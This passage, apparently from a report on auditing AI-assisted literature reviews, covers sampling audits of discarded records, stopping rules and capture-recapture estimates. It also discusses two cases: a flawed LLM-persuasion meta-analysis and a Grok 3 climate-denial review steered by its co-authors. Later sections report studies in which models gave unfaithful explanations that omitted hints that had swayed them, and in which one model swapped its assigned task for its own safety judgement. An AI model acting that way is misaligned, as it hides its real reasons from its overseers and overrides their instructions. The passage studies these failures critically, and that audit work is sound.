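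AutoSynthesis added three studies. One measured whether people liked messages from a language model, not whether the messages persuaded them, and the team accepts that including it was a mistake. The system's instructions may have encouraged this, since they told the planning agent to "err heavily on the side of inclusion" and the eligibility agent to include papers when in doubt. But loose criteria cannot make up for a narrow search, because the system can only include papers it has found.

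Another addition appears to be a second copy of a study AutoSynthesis already had. The list of included studies contains a paper by Bai, Voelkel and colleagues under two titles. Both entries describe the same three experiments, which tested arguments by GPT-3 about a smoking ban, by GPT-3.5 about an assault weapons ban, and by GPT-3.5 about several policies. *Artificial intelligence can persuade humans on political issues*, an earlier version under a third title, describes three experiments with 4,836 participants, while the journal version has 4,829. AutoSynthesis removes duplicates by comparing titles, so a paper that changes its title between preprint and journal can enter twice. The team counted the copy as a relevant addition when it corrected the system's precision from 62.5% to 87.5%. Treating the copy as a duplicate gives 75%.

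AutoSynthesis also took several results from the same participants. Six of its 20 effect sizes come from one paper on vaccination messages, with three outcomes for each of two experiments. Hölbling and colleagues allowed one effect size per experiment, which would leave about 11 of the 20. A standard random-effects model treats all 20 as independent, which makes the interval too narrow. The same thing happened in the six-study example when one group of participants counted twice.

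The team checked whether the estimate depended heavily on any single result by removing results one at a time. The pooled g stayed between about 0.13 and 0.16. This check cannot detect the duplicates, because removing one copy leaves the other in place, and it cannot show how the missing studies would have changed the estimate.

### Newer evidence or a different comparison

Changes in the evidence could explain only a few of the differences, although the human search ended on 22 May 2025 and the AutoSynthesis search took place in July 2026.

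| Difference in the AutoSynthesis evidence | Could newer evidence explain it? |
|---|---|
| A study of vaccine chatbots that the human review lacks | Yes, it apparently came out after the human search |
| Two effect sizes for the model DeepSeek v3 | Possibly |
| Two studies missing | No, the human team already had them |
| Three experiments entered twice | No |
| A 2023 study of preferences | No, it is irrelevant |
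| Several outcomes from one experiment | No |

The vaccine study probably did not raise the estimate, since according to its title chatbots "do not outperform standard public health messaging". The DeepSeek results, which might have raised it, come from an experiment in which language models and paid human persuaders tried to influence people taking a quiz. The human review used only the paper's results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers later revised the paper, retitled it *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), and may have added DeepSeek then. Even so, newer evidence accounts for at most three of the 20 effect sizes.

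A more important difference is what the language models' messages were compared with. The human review required a comparison with a human persuader. The question given to AutoSynthesis allowed "non-LLM or human-authored control messages", which also covers neutral text. Suppose a language model's message and a human's message each raise support for a policy by 3 points on a 100-point scale, an unrelated text has no effect, and the standard deviation is 20. The model's g is then 0 against the human's message and 0.15 against the unrelated text.

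The Bai experiments allowed both comparisons because some participants read messages by ordinary people and control groups read neutral, unrelated text, according to Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, quotes the co-author Robb Willer as finding the AI messages "about as persuasive as" the human ones, which implies a g near zero for that comparison. But the four effect sizes that AutoSynthesis lists for GPT-3.5, all from these experiments, average 0.173, so the system probably used the neutral text as the comparison, at least in part.

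In a rough calculation from the published subgroup averages, counting each experiment once leaves the average close to 0.14, with a wider interval, so the duplicates do not explain the gap between the reviews. If the three Bai experiments also came out near zero, the average would fall to about 0.08, which is inside the human review's interval. The calculation is rough because it gives every experiment equal weight, but it suggests that the choice of comparison is one of the likelier explanations for the gap.

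To decide between the two estimates, a reader would need to see the two groups compared, the outcome, and the passage the numbers came from for each of the 20 effect sizes. AutoSynthesis stores this information, and the team promises to release its data and code. Someone could then rerun the analysis using only comparisons with human persuaders and one effect size per experiment, adding the two missing studies and removing the irrelevant one. Adding the newer results as a separate step would show whether they change the answer.

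The human estimate deserves scrutiny too. One person screened the papers, consulting a colleague only on uncertain cases, and the search found only papers with a word such as "persuasion" in the title. Both reviews cover models from 2025 or earlier, so neither estimate applies to current ones. For those older models, both conclusions could be true, because their messages may persuade better than neutral text and about as well as messages by people.

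### The climate review credited to Grok 3

*A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* (Grok 3 beta, Cohler and colleagues, 2025) concludes that natural processes explain recent warming better than human emissions do. The review appeared in *Science of Climate Change* in March 2025, with the chatbot and four people as authors. Its conclusion contradicts decades of evidence that human greenhouse gas emissions are warming the planet.

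The review's methods section describes no literature search, eligibility criteria or discarded records. The review also omits the prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how the human co-authors worded the question. In a statement at the end, the co-authors report that they steered the work and pointed out that Grok 3 had omitted recent papers by "authors like Hermann Harde and Willie Soon". Grok 3 then revised its assessment. Soon is one of the four co-authors. Jacob's article for the news agency AFP, *Experts warn ‘AI-written’ paper is latest spin on climate change denial*, identifies Harde as the journal's editor-in-chief, and the review thanks the editor-in-chief for careful edits.

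Harde or one of the review's human co-authors wrote or co-wrote ten of its 47 references. These works support two of the main arguments: that carbon dioxide stays in the air for only a few years, and that changes in the sun could explain much of the warming. The review cites no reply to Harde's work on the carbon cycle. It also doesn't mention the weakness that NASA's Gavin Schmidt described to Jacob. Schmidt said that a study by Soon's group relies on a single outlying reconstruction of the sun's output, which researchers have since re-examined and found to be "completely made up".

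The review's own figures contradict some of its reasoning. It dismisses human emissions because they are only 4% of the carbon that moves through the atmosphere each year, but most of that movement is a two-way exchange that cancels out. The review puts human emissions at 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, ocean uptake at about 5 billion and land uptake at about 3 billion. On these figures, nature removes more carbon than it adds, and 2 billion tonnes of the human contribution stay in the air every year.

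The review also compares climate models with temperature records from 114 stations in the United States, which cover a small part of the globe over less than two decades. The global satellite record it cites shows warming of 0.13°C per decade. A reader can make these checks without seeing the prompts, and can therefore reject parts of the argument without knowing who wrote them.

### The claim of machine neutrality

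The co-authors write that the final version represents Grok 3's "true belief", although they report in the same statement that they had prompted it to change its assessment. Supporters promoted the review by pointing to its AI authorship. According to Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?*, one website announced that the first peer-reviewed climate paper led by an AI had "confirmed" that climate change was a hoax. A blog post by Robert Malone, known for spreading false claims about vaccines, helped the review reach a large audience.

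This promotion presented an old argument as the finding of a machine with no stake in the matter. Ashwinee Panda, an AI safety researcher, told Jacob that anyone could say "I didn't write this, the AI did, so this is unbiased" without evidence. Black Dot Research's *Has a new AI-authored paper proven that climate change is a "scam"?* similarly argues that, without the prompts, nobody can separate the chatbot's contribution from its co-authors'.

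Peer review gave little reason to trust the paper. The journal accepted it 12 days after submission and did not name the reviewers. Science Feedback also points out that the journal's stated aim is to publish work that contradicts the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

Critics also cited a post in which Grok's account on X disowned the review and called it "scientifically unsound". The post is poor evidence of who wrote the paper, because a chatbot answering questions on X has no memory of a drafting session elsewhere. Its disavowal is no more reliable than its "true belief". The climate scientist Andrew Dessler, quoted in Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, called the models behind chatbots "really quite malleable" and said that users can get a particular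 viewpoint by asking for it.

The co-authors defended the review in a Camp Constitution press release, *Scientists Demand Retraction of AFP Article, Challenge Critics to Public Debate*, which they say they drafted with Grok 3. They say that Grok 3 did extensive data analysis and was the "intellectual backbone" of the work, that many of the 47 sources align with the IPCC, and that the post on X came from an outdated version of Grok. They also say that the review had no outside funding. AFP had reported that Soon received more than a million dollars from the fossil fuel industry over the years, and they respond that his employer managed all the money.

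The co-authors' reply about funding deserves some weight, since earlier grants do not show that anyone paid for this review, and a paper's funding does not settle whether it is right. Their answer about the prompts is much weaker. Elisabeth Bik, who investigates scientific misconduct, had noted that the paper did not include them. The co-authors call this a double standard, because nobody asks human scientists to reveal their thought processes. But prompts are instructions, and their closest equivalents in a human review are the protocol and the search strategy, which systematic reviewers do publish.

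A better defence would be that experts often suggest papers a review has missed. The vitamin D reviewers, for example, asked colleagues about further trials. Such suggestions are useful when reviewers judge them by rules fixed in advance and look equally hard for evidence on the other side. The climate review records no such rules, and the only additions its co-authors mention are by people who share their view.

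### An open error and a steered answer

The two cases leave an outsider with very different material to check.

| | AutoSynthesis | Grok 3 review |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | Published | Withheld |
| Instructions to the model | Published | Withheld |
| Search | Databases and method described | None described |
| Eligibility criteria | General rules published | None stated |
| Sources | Chosen by the system from its search results | Partly supplied by the co-authors |
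| Comparison with other work | A human review by two of the same researchers | Evidence selected to support the argument |

AutoSynthesis went wrong mainly in finding studies, selecting them and deciding what to compare. Nothing in the paper suggests that the developers wanted a positive result, and they published the tables that show the duplicate and the doubtful comparison. Their summary overstated the agreement, but readers can correct this using the same paper.

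In the climate review, people with a known position supplied sources that supported it, and the chatbot's verdict moved towards that position. Lahlou and colleagues' experiment on food systems showed that a different set of papers can change a review's slant even when the prompt stays the same. The climate co-authors may have changed both the papers and the prompt, and only a full transcript would show how much each mattered. It would also be useful to run the original question several times without the added papers, then with them, and then with the published criticism of them as well.

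These two cases can't show how often such failures happen. This section includes them because enough information is public to trace the errors, and the climate review also because it became notorious. The cases also involve different models, Grok 3 from early 2025 and GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from 2026. Estimating how often these failures happen would require auditing a random sample of AI syntheses in the same way, including those nobody has complained about.

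An open pipeline also would not stop someone who wanted a particular answer. AutoSynthesis lets users change the search terms, the databases and other parts of the protocol, so here too someone could run many versions, at $1.50 each, and publish only one.

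## Sampling the discarded studies to estimate what was missed

Readers could tell that AutoSynthesis had lost two studies only because a human review had already listed them. Most questions have no such list, but if a system saved the records it rejected, people can run a sampling audit. They read a random sample of those records, count the relevant ones and estimate how many the whole discarded set contains. Lawyers use the same check on searches of company documents and call it an elusion test.

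Pipelines that store every decision are easy to audit this way, but research agents are harder to audit because someone has to recover the rejected records from their logs.

### The steps of an audit

1. Freeze the discarded set. The team saves every rejected record with the decision, the stated reason and the model version, and changes nothing afterwards. Nobody has to run the system again, which may be impossible anyway. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, report that an AI assistant made 668 of their screening decisions in interactive sessions, with no single prompt or model version. They cannot reproduce those decisions, but they could still audit them because they had kept every excluded record.

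2. Fix the sample size and draw the sample at random. A program should pick the records, using a saved random seed so that others can repeat the draw. If people pick records that look interesting, the result says nothing about the rest.

3. Have people judge the sample without seeing the AI's label or reason. It helps to mix in some records that the AI kept, so that the readers cannot assume every record is a reject. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, did this with 178 kept and 207 rejected records, which two people judged separately.

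4. Estimate the number missed and the recall:

number missed = N × k / n

recall = R / (R + number missed)

N is the number of discarded records, n the number sampled, k the number of relevant records in the sample, and R the number of relevant studies the system kept.

5. Calculate how bad the true figure could be. If the sample contains no relevant records, the formula in step 4 gives zero missed studies and perfect recall, which is too optimistic. Suppose that a share p of the discarded records is relevant. The chance that n random records include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

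upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

### How large a clean sample has to be

Suppose an AI system kept 300 relevant studies and discarded 10,000 records. Two people read 500 of the discarded records and find none relevant. The upper bound on the share of discarded records that are relevant is 0.6%, so up to about 60 relevant studies may be missing, and recall is at least about 83% (300 out of 360).

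| Discarded records read, none relevant | Upper bound on share relevant | Studies that may be missing | Recall is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 | 50% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 91% |
| 1,900 | 0.16% | 16 | 95% |

The simple formula assumes the discarded set is infinite. Someone who has read 1,700 of 10,000 records has already seen about a sixth of them, and correcting for this lowers the sample required for 95% recall from about 1,900 to about 1,700, which is still a lot of reading for a team using AI to reduce its workload.

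If 1 of the 500 sampled records is relevant, the best estimate is 20 missed studies and a recall of 94%. But the upper bound rises to about 95 missed studies, which puts the lower bound on recall at only 76%.

The number of studies kept matters as much as the sample. If the system had kept 30 relevant studies instead of 300, the same clean sample of 500 would guarantee only that recall was at least 33%. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, stress that a low share of relevant records in the unread pile does not imply high recall. The pile may be huge, or relevant studies may be rare among all the records.

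### Sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely

Models can attach a confidence level or a reason to each rejection. Auditors can then divide the discarded set into groups, called strata, and read more from the groups where they expect mistakes. They have to undo this imbalance when they calculate the result, by weighting each group by its size:

share missed = Σ (Nₕ / N) × (kₕ / nₕ)

Nₕ is the number of discarded records in group h, nₕ the number sampled from it and kₕ the number of those that are relevant. Suppose the 10,000 discarded records divide like this:

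| Group | Discarded | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model was confident | 9,000 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Model was unsure | 1,000 | 250 | 10 | 40 |

Without weighting by group, 10 relevant records in 500 would suggest 200 missed studies, but the weighted estimate is 40. A sensible team would read the other 750 unsure records, which should yield about 30 more studies. It would also extend the sample of confident rejections, since finding no relevant records in a sample of 250 still allows for up to 107 missed studies among 9,000.

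The weighted estimate stays valid even if the model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy. The groups would then have similar error rates, and the auditors would gain no precision from dividing the studies by confidence. Grouping the studies by the stated reason for exclusion works the same way, and it can also reveal a criterion that the system keeps misapplying.

### Four audits from 2026

Several literature surveys published in 2026 include an audit of this kind. Nong's team surveyed data on software security flaws. Mughal and Bilal surveyed research on AI models that decide whether software works correctly. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, by Li, Varquez and colleagues, reviews research on the heat that human activity releases in cities. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, by Wang, maps 14,767 papers that introduce or update tests for language models.

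| Audit | Records discarded | Records read | Relevant among those read | Relevant records possibly still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nong and colleagues | 591 | 122 | 7 | about 21 (3 to 39) |
| Mughal and Bilal | 2,067 | 207 | 1 | about 9 (0 to 50) |
| Li, Varquez and colleagues, confident rejections | at least 1,400 | 90 | 0 | up to 55 to 90 |
| Wang, abstracts the AI excluded | 131,525 | 50 | 0 | up to about 7,600 |

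Nong and colleagues have the strongest result. Their readers checked at least two records from each of 41 exclusion categories, so small categories were over-represented. Of the 122 records sampled, 7 (5.7%) had been wrongly excluded. Weighting by category size lowered the error rate to 4.5%, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 8.4%. At that rate, about 21 of the 469 records that nobody had reread would have been wrongly excluded. The corpus held 1,522 papers by then, so the screening's estimated recall is 98.6%.

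That figure is weak evidence about AI screening, however, because the high recall came from people rereading every exclusion. Keyword rules, an AI assistant and the authors had originally excluded 808 records. Three authors then reread all of them without seeing the original reasons and restored 217. By the final estimates, the original screening had kept only about 84% of the eligible papers. Some of the 217 may have been restored because the team reworded one criterion partway through to make it clearer, rather than because the original exclusion was a mistake.

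The audit by Mughal and Bilal is a more direct test of a recent model. Claude Opus 4.8 screened 2,245 titles and abstracts and rejected 2,067. The readers checked a random 10% of the rejections, grouped by reason, and found one record that the model should have kept. Mughal and Bilal report a recall of 99.1%, or 114 of the 115 relevant records the readers saw. But the readers saw all of the kept records and only a tenth of the rejected ones, so the one miss represents about ten. Adjusting for this lowers recall to about 92%, and the published interval for the miss rate corresponds to a recall between about 69% and 99%. "Relevant" means worth reading in full, and only 54 of the 114 unique records that reached that stage qualified for the review, so ten missed records might mean five missed studies.

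In the urban heat review, Claude Opus 4.7 first rejected 2,522 of 3,035 records. The team then repeated the screening on the 2,497 records the model had rejected with high or medium confidence. The second run flagged 154 of them for another look, and 25 eventually entered the review. A repeat run can therefore recover some studies with little effort before an audit begins.

The team then sampled 150 of the remaining 2,343 rejections. None of the 90 high-confidence rejections in the sample was relevant, and the team reports an upper bound of about 4% on the share of relevant papers in that group. Because the team sampled medium-confidence rejections more heavily, the high-confidence group must have held at least 1,400 records, so it could still contain 55 or more relevant papers that are missing from the final corpus of 577.

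The 60 medium-confidence rejections in the sample also turned out to contain no relevant papers, although readers had initially flagged nine. Because of those flags, the team checked the rest of that group and found 12 papers that belonged in the review. Finding no relevant papers in a sample of 60 is not enough reason to stop searching, because it only puts an upper bound of about 5% on the share of relevant papers in the group.

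Wang's sample is too small to show that few eligible papers were missed. Finding none among 50 excluded abstracts gives an upper bound of 5.8%, or about 7,600 of the 131,525 excluded, which is half as many papers as the map contains. This bound assumes a simple random sample, but Wang drew ten abstracts from each year. A simpler program had already removed 980,323 records before the language model screened the rest. A sample of 200 of those records contained no eligible papers, which still allows for up to about 14,600 more. Wang also read 100 of the 25,079 records that the model had classified as uncertain and excluded, and found one eligible paper, which suggests around 250 in that group.

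Wang acknowledges that these checks do not prove that omissions are negligible. A useful check on the 131,525 abstracts was feasible, though. Wang would have needed a sample of about 500, with no wrongly discarded studies in it, to show that this stage alone had not pushed recall below 95%. The same check on the 980,323 records would have required a sample of nearly 3,800.

### Rules for deciding when to stop reading

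The same mathematics applies when people do the reading and a model only decides the order. In this arrangement, called active learning, the model ranks the records, people judge the top ones, and the model updates its ranking. Relevant studies tend to come early, so the team would like to stop before reading every record. The unread records then form the discarded set.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen turn the sampling audit into a stopping rule. The team sets a target recall t, such as 95%, and at some point switches from ranked reading to random draws from the unread records. It then calculates the smallest number of relevant studies, K, that the unread pile must have held if recall is still below the target:

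K = (R + k)/t − R + 1, rounded down

Here R is the number of relevant studies found before the random draws began, and k the number found during them. The test asks how likely the team would have been to find so few if the pile had really held K:

p = P(X ≤ k), where X follows a hypergeometric distribution with N records in the pile, K of them relevant, and n drawn

The hypergeometric distribution describes draws without replacement, so it accounts for the pile shrinking. If p is below 5%, the team can stop.

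In the example with 300 studies found and 10,000 records left, K is 16, because 300 out of 316 is just under 95%. After 500 clean draws, p is still 44%. It falls to 5% after about 1,700, the lower of the two earlier figures. If one relevant record turns up, the team has to read about 2,500.

Rare topics require much larger samples. One of the 21 test datasets had 47 relevant records among 5,999. When the ranking had brought up 45 of them, 5,029 records remained, and the team would have to rule out as few as three relevant ones among them. By the same formula, that takes about 3,200 draws without finding a relevant record. In a dataset on proton beam therapy, the team would have to rule out 13 relevant records among 3,369, which takes about 700 such draws.

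Callaghan and Müller-Hansen compared this test with simpler rules, running each one 100 times on every dataset.

| Stopping rule | Average reading saved | Runs that missed the 95% recall target |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical test on random draws | 15% | 3.3% |
| Same test applied to the most recently read records | 17% | 0.95% |
| Stop after 50 irrelevant records in a row | 41% | 39% |

The statistical rules achieved the reliability they were designed for, but lost most of the savings in screening work. The ranking model was deliberately basic, and a better one would save more. The mathematics also assumes a single test, but the procedure repeats the test after every record. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen did not correct for this and argue from their results that it matters little in practice. It would matter if a team kept drawing new small samples until one passed. Each attempt has up to a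 5% chance of passing a system that should fail, and ten independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one such pass to as much as 40%.

Later tests confirm that the simple rules are unsafe. In *When to stop reviewing*, Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026) ran 35,000 simulated screenings with ASReview, a popular ranking tool. To find every relevant study, a reader had to screen an average of 2.9% of the records in one dataset and 76.9% in another, so no fixed percentage works for both. Estimating the total from a small initial sample and stopping at that number worked in only 2% of the simulations, and one simulation missed 84 studies. Finding every study is a stricter standard than 95% recall, but missing 84 would be a failure by most standards.

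In *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) propose three minimum requirements for a rule on when to stop screening. Users should be able to set a target recall and know how confident they can be of having reached it, and the rule should need no settings that depend on knowing the answer. "Stop after 50 irrelevant records" meets none of these requirements. They note that on some datasets, this rule stopped at a recall of 53% or lower in the worst 5% of runs.

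Many published reviews give readers no stopping rule to assess. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* covers reviews from Cochrane and two similar organisations. Of the 96 that let software exclude records automatically, 57 did not state when or why human reading stopped, and only seven discussed the possible biases or limitations.

### Planting studies that should be found

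Auditors can also start from studies they already know to be relevant. They hide some of these among the records before screening and count how many the system keeps. If its true recall is r, the chance that it keeps all m planted studies is rᵐ, so a perfect result gives a lower bound:

recall is at least 0.05^(1/m)

If the AI keeps all ten planted studies, this shows a recall of at least 74%. To show a recall of at least 95%, it must keep all of 59 planted studies. Auditors can use this method without reading the discarded studies. They can also test the search by withholding their list of studies and checking whether the search returns them.

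The formula assumes that the known studies are a random sample of all relevant studies, but the ones an expert can name are usually well known and clearly described. A language model may even recognise them from its training. Finding every famous trial is therefore weak evidence that the model would find an obscure one with a vague abstract, though missing a known study is still a clear warning.

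One solution is to find the test studies by random reading. In the "target" method, reviewers read random records until they have found a set number of relevant ones, then screen the ranked list from the top until all of those have turned up. *Modelling Stopping Criteria for Search Results using Poisson Processes* (2019) describes how this guarantees a minimum recall with a stated probability. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) tested the method on reviews of diagnostic tests and found that a target of five studies gave an average recall of 99.9% but saved only a third of the reading. Random reading is slow when relevant studies are rare. In the example with 300 relevant studies among 10,300 records, finding 59 of them would mean reading about 2,000 records, slightly more than the sampling audit requires.

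### Comparing two searches

None of the checks on discarded records can count studies that the search never returned. A method from ecology can attempt it. To estimate the fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark and release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. Reviewers can treat two independent searches as the two catches:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

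Suppose search A finds 200 relevant studies, search B finds 150, and 120 appear in both. B found 60% of A's studies, so its 150 should be about 60% of all relevant studies, which makes the total about 250. Together the searches found 230, so about 20 are missing from both.

*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a related method to screening. If several searches or screeners are used, and f₁ studies are found by exactly one of them and f₂ by exactly two, Chao's estimator gives f₁²/(2f₂) as an approximate minimum for the number they all missed. With 40 studies found once and 20 found twice, the estimate is that they missed at least about 40 more.

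This assumes that the searches miss studies independently, and AI searches often do not. In the Spanish plume test, Codex found 42 of the 102 articles without library access and ChatGPT Deep Research found 40. All five tools together found only 57, so those two must have shared at least 25. The formula would then estimate the total at 67 or fewer, which is at least a third too low.

Both tools ran on the same model and faced the same paywalls, so they often missed the same articles. An estimate from two such searches is best read as a minimum. Pairing an AI search with a librarian's database search, or with a check of reference lists, should make the estimate more accurate.

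### What an audit leaves out

A sampling audit covers only the records the search returned, and this is its most important limit. Nong and colleagues say that their 98.6% does not measure the search. Mughal and Bilal followed the references and citations of their 54 included studies and found another 29, more than a third of their final total. Some of these were probably newer than the original search, but an audit of the discarded records could not have found any that the search had missed. Records can also drop out later, when a system reads the full text or fails to extract a result, and each of these stages needs its own sample.

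An audit also depends on the people who judge the sample. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* warns of errors from fatigue and from readers who include too many records. If readers recognise only 80% of the relevant records they see, a clean sample of 500 allows for up to 75 missed studies instead of 60.

Wrongly accepting irrelevant records distorts the estimate more than wrongly rejecting relevant ones, because relevant records are so rare. A reader who wrongly accepts 1% of irrelevant records would report five relevant ones in a sample of 500, which suggests 100 missed studies among 10,000 discarded records when there may be none. If the team behind the heat review had not checked the full texts, its nine flagged records would have implied that 15% of the medium-confidence rejections were mistakes.

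Reasonable readers also disagree about which records to keep, as Mughal and Bilal did for 37 of the 385 they checked. In 29 of those cases, one chose "exclude" and the other "maybe", and they excluded all 29. If they had kept them instead, each one that came from the sample of rejected records would have added about ten to the estimated number missed.

Finally, recall counts every study equally. A vitamin D review that lost only the D-Health trial would have a recall of 97.5%, but it would lack 16,000 participants and 13% of the weight. Losses can also be concentrated in particular kinds of work. Of the 217 papers that Nong's team restored, 155 contained programs that trigger a security flaw and 54 contained records of what software did when it ran. The original screening's recall was much lower for these kinds of work than it was overall.

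Fletcher and Stevenson measured how often a review that misses relevant studies still reaches the same conclusion. They took 135 results from Cochrane reviews of diagnostic tests and asked whether each test met a fixed standard, such as detecting more than 75% of people with the disease. Stopping after finding at least 70% of the relevant studies gave the same answer as the full evidence in 88.9% of cases. Another rule was to stop only when the 95% interval lay entirely on one side of the standard. This used 41.5% of the relevant studies on average and matched the full evidence in 92.6% of cases, because reading continued when the result was close to the standard. These figures might not hold for a literature in which early and late studies disagree.

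*Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* recommends tracking several measures together, including how much the pooled estimate changes as studies are added and whether the review has found every subgroup it needs. The protocol should state in advance how much change is acceptable. If an audit of the discarded studies finds relevant ones, the team can add them to the meta-analysis and see whether the result changes.

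## Testing the reasons given for discarding studies

A sampling audit estimates how many relevant studies a system discarded, but it doesn't show why. The cause matters because a misapplied rule needs a different remedy from random slips. It also matters because a system that discards studies partly because of their results will bias the answer, even if its recall is high. Many tools now give a reason for each exclusion. An auditor can check that reason against the paper, but it is harder to tell whether the system discarded the study for that reason.

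### The record for each discarded study

Kataoka, Banno and colleagues (2026), in *TiAb Review Plugin*, describe a free browser extension that keeps an unusually full record. When its language model excludes a paper after reading the full text, the tool stores the following details:

| Stored detail | Invented example | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Stage and decision | Full text, exclude | Check each stage separately |
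| Criterion | Ineligible outcome | Reread all exclusions under one rule together |
| Quotation and page | "Participants reported colds at the final visit", page 4 | Check that the passage exists and supports the reason |
| Model, settings and time | Gemini 3.0 Flash, 3 October 2026 | See whether the model changed partway through |
| Prompt and eligibility criteria | A saved copy | Run the same task again |

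The model gives only one main reason for discarding each paper. A trial with the wrong participants and no placebo group might be listed only under "ineligible population". If someone later relaxed the population rule, the trial would still not qualify, but the record would not show this. A separate verdict on every criterion would solve the problem.

Kataoka and colleagues tested title and abstract screening on 16,645 records from five sepsis reviews. The model kept 94% to 100% of the relevant records in each review and missed four in total. This is good evidence that it made few wrong exclusions on those reviews, but not that its reasons were right, because a correct exclusion counts as a success even when the reason is wrong. The test also used Gemini 3.0 Flash, while the tool's default is the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Kataoka and colleagues have not yet tested the accuracy of the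 full-text stage.

Elicit also stores a reason and a supporting quotation for every screening decision. The company reports a sensitivity of 97% for abstracts and 99.5% for full texts, but its announcement does not describe the test set. These figures, too, measure only the decisions, not the reasons given for them.

### Why a stated reason may not explain the decision

In the TiAb plugin, the model gives each abstract a probability of being relevant, along with its reasons, and the user sets a cut-off with a slider. The decision on an abstract therefore does not follow directly from the stated reasons. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 would keep some abstracts that had been discarded, but the reasons stored for them would stay the same.

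The problem remains even if the model makes the decision itself. A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, so the explanation may not describe what led to the decision. A model might reject a trial because the trial's conclusion conflicts with most of its training data, but give the small sample as the reason. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer.

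The reason a model gives for excluding a study can justify the exclusion even if it isn't what led the model to exclude it. If the protocol requires a control group and a trial has none, the trial should be excluded. The danger is that the model applies the rule selectively. Suppose ten trials lack a control group, and the model discards only the five that found no benefit. Each exclusion would pass a check against the protocol, but the remaining evidence would be biased.

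### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether 12 open-weight models mentioned the hints that had influenced their answers when explaining them. The test used 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint, such as a suggestion of which answer the user prefers. Hints influenced 10,276 answers. The share of explanations that mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young also cites an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which the rates were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

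These models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A screening tool that stores only the short final reason may therefore lose the more informative text.

The exact rates are uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Exam questions with planted hints are also very different from screening, and stronger models have since appeared.

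*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines the reasoning of models that failed to follow their source material. GPT-4o's reasoning most often discussed the structure of the documents and never mentioned that the model had overridden them. Claude Sonnet's reasoning looked responsible, but the model had replaced its assigned task with a safety judgement. An auditor would need to see the original prompt as well as the explanation to notice this substitution.

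### Stated reasons in review work

*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test, which concerns risk-of-bias ratings. It used a Cochrane checklist with 22 factual questions about a trial and fixed rules that turn the answers into a rating for each of five areas. Ten models answered the questions and also rated each area directly, so the team could compare each direct rating with the one the rules produced from the model's own answers.

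Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings matched its stated answers 87.6% of the time and Qwen3 32B's only 51.4%, so the models often gave ratings that their own answers did not support. Calculating the ratings from the answers by rule improved accuracy by 2% to 24%, depending on the model. A screening tool could work the same way, with the model judging each criterion and ordinary code making the final decision from the recorded judgements. Factors the model doesn't mention could still influence each judgement.

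Huang and colleagues also compared the passages the models quoted with those that experts had chosen. Depending on the model, 31.6% to 48.3% of all ratings were correct but came with a passage that did not closely match the experts' choice. The team calls these "blind guesses", which is too strong, because a match required 80% overlap and a paper may support the same rating in several places. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate fell from 46% to 3.1% when a match required only 10% overlap.

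Even when a model quoted nearly the same passage as the experts, it gave the wrong rating 18.6% to 40.1% of the time. An auditor who confirms that a quotation is real and relevant still has to check the judgement based on it.

There is less evidence about the reasons given for screening decisions. *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) describes a pilot in which three experts rated 95% of the explanations for excluded passages as clear or highly clear, though an invented explanation can also be clear.

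*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) examined why models and people disagreed in six software engineering reviews. It lists 49 cases in which a model excluded a paper that people had kept. In 12 of these, the disagreement was over how broadly to read a key term. One model, for example, did not count Volvo Trucks as part of the software industry. In four cases, the people were wrong. The reasons a model gives can reveal an ambiguous criterion, but the study did not test whether those reasons had caused the decisions.

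Models may also reach the same decision for different reasons. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reports that agreement between models averaged 0.864 on whether to keep a paper but 0.778 on individual inclusion criteria, where 1 is perfect agreement. No one seems to have planted a hint in a screening task and checked whether the model's stated reason for excluding a paper mentioned it.

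### Running the same task again

Auditors can also test a system without trusting its explanations, by changing one thing and seeing whether the decisions change.

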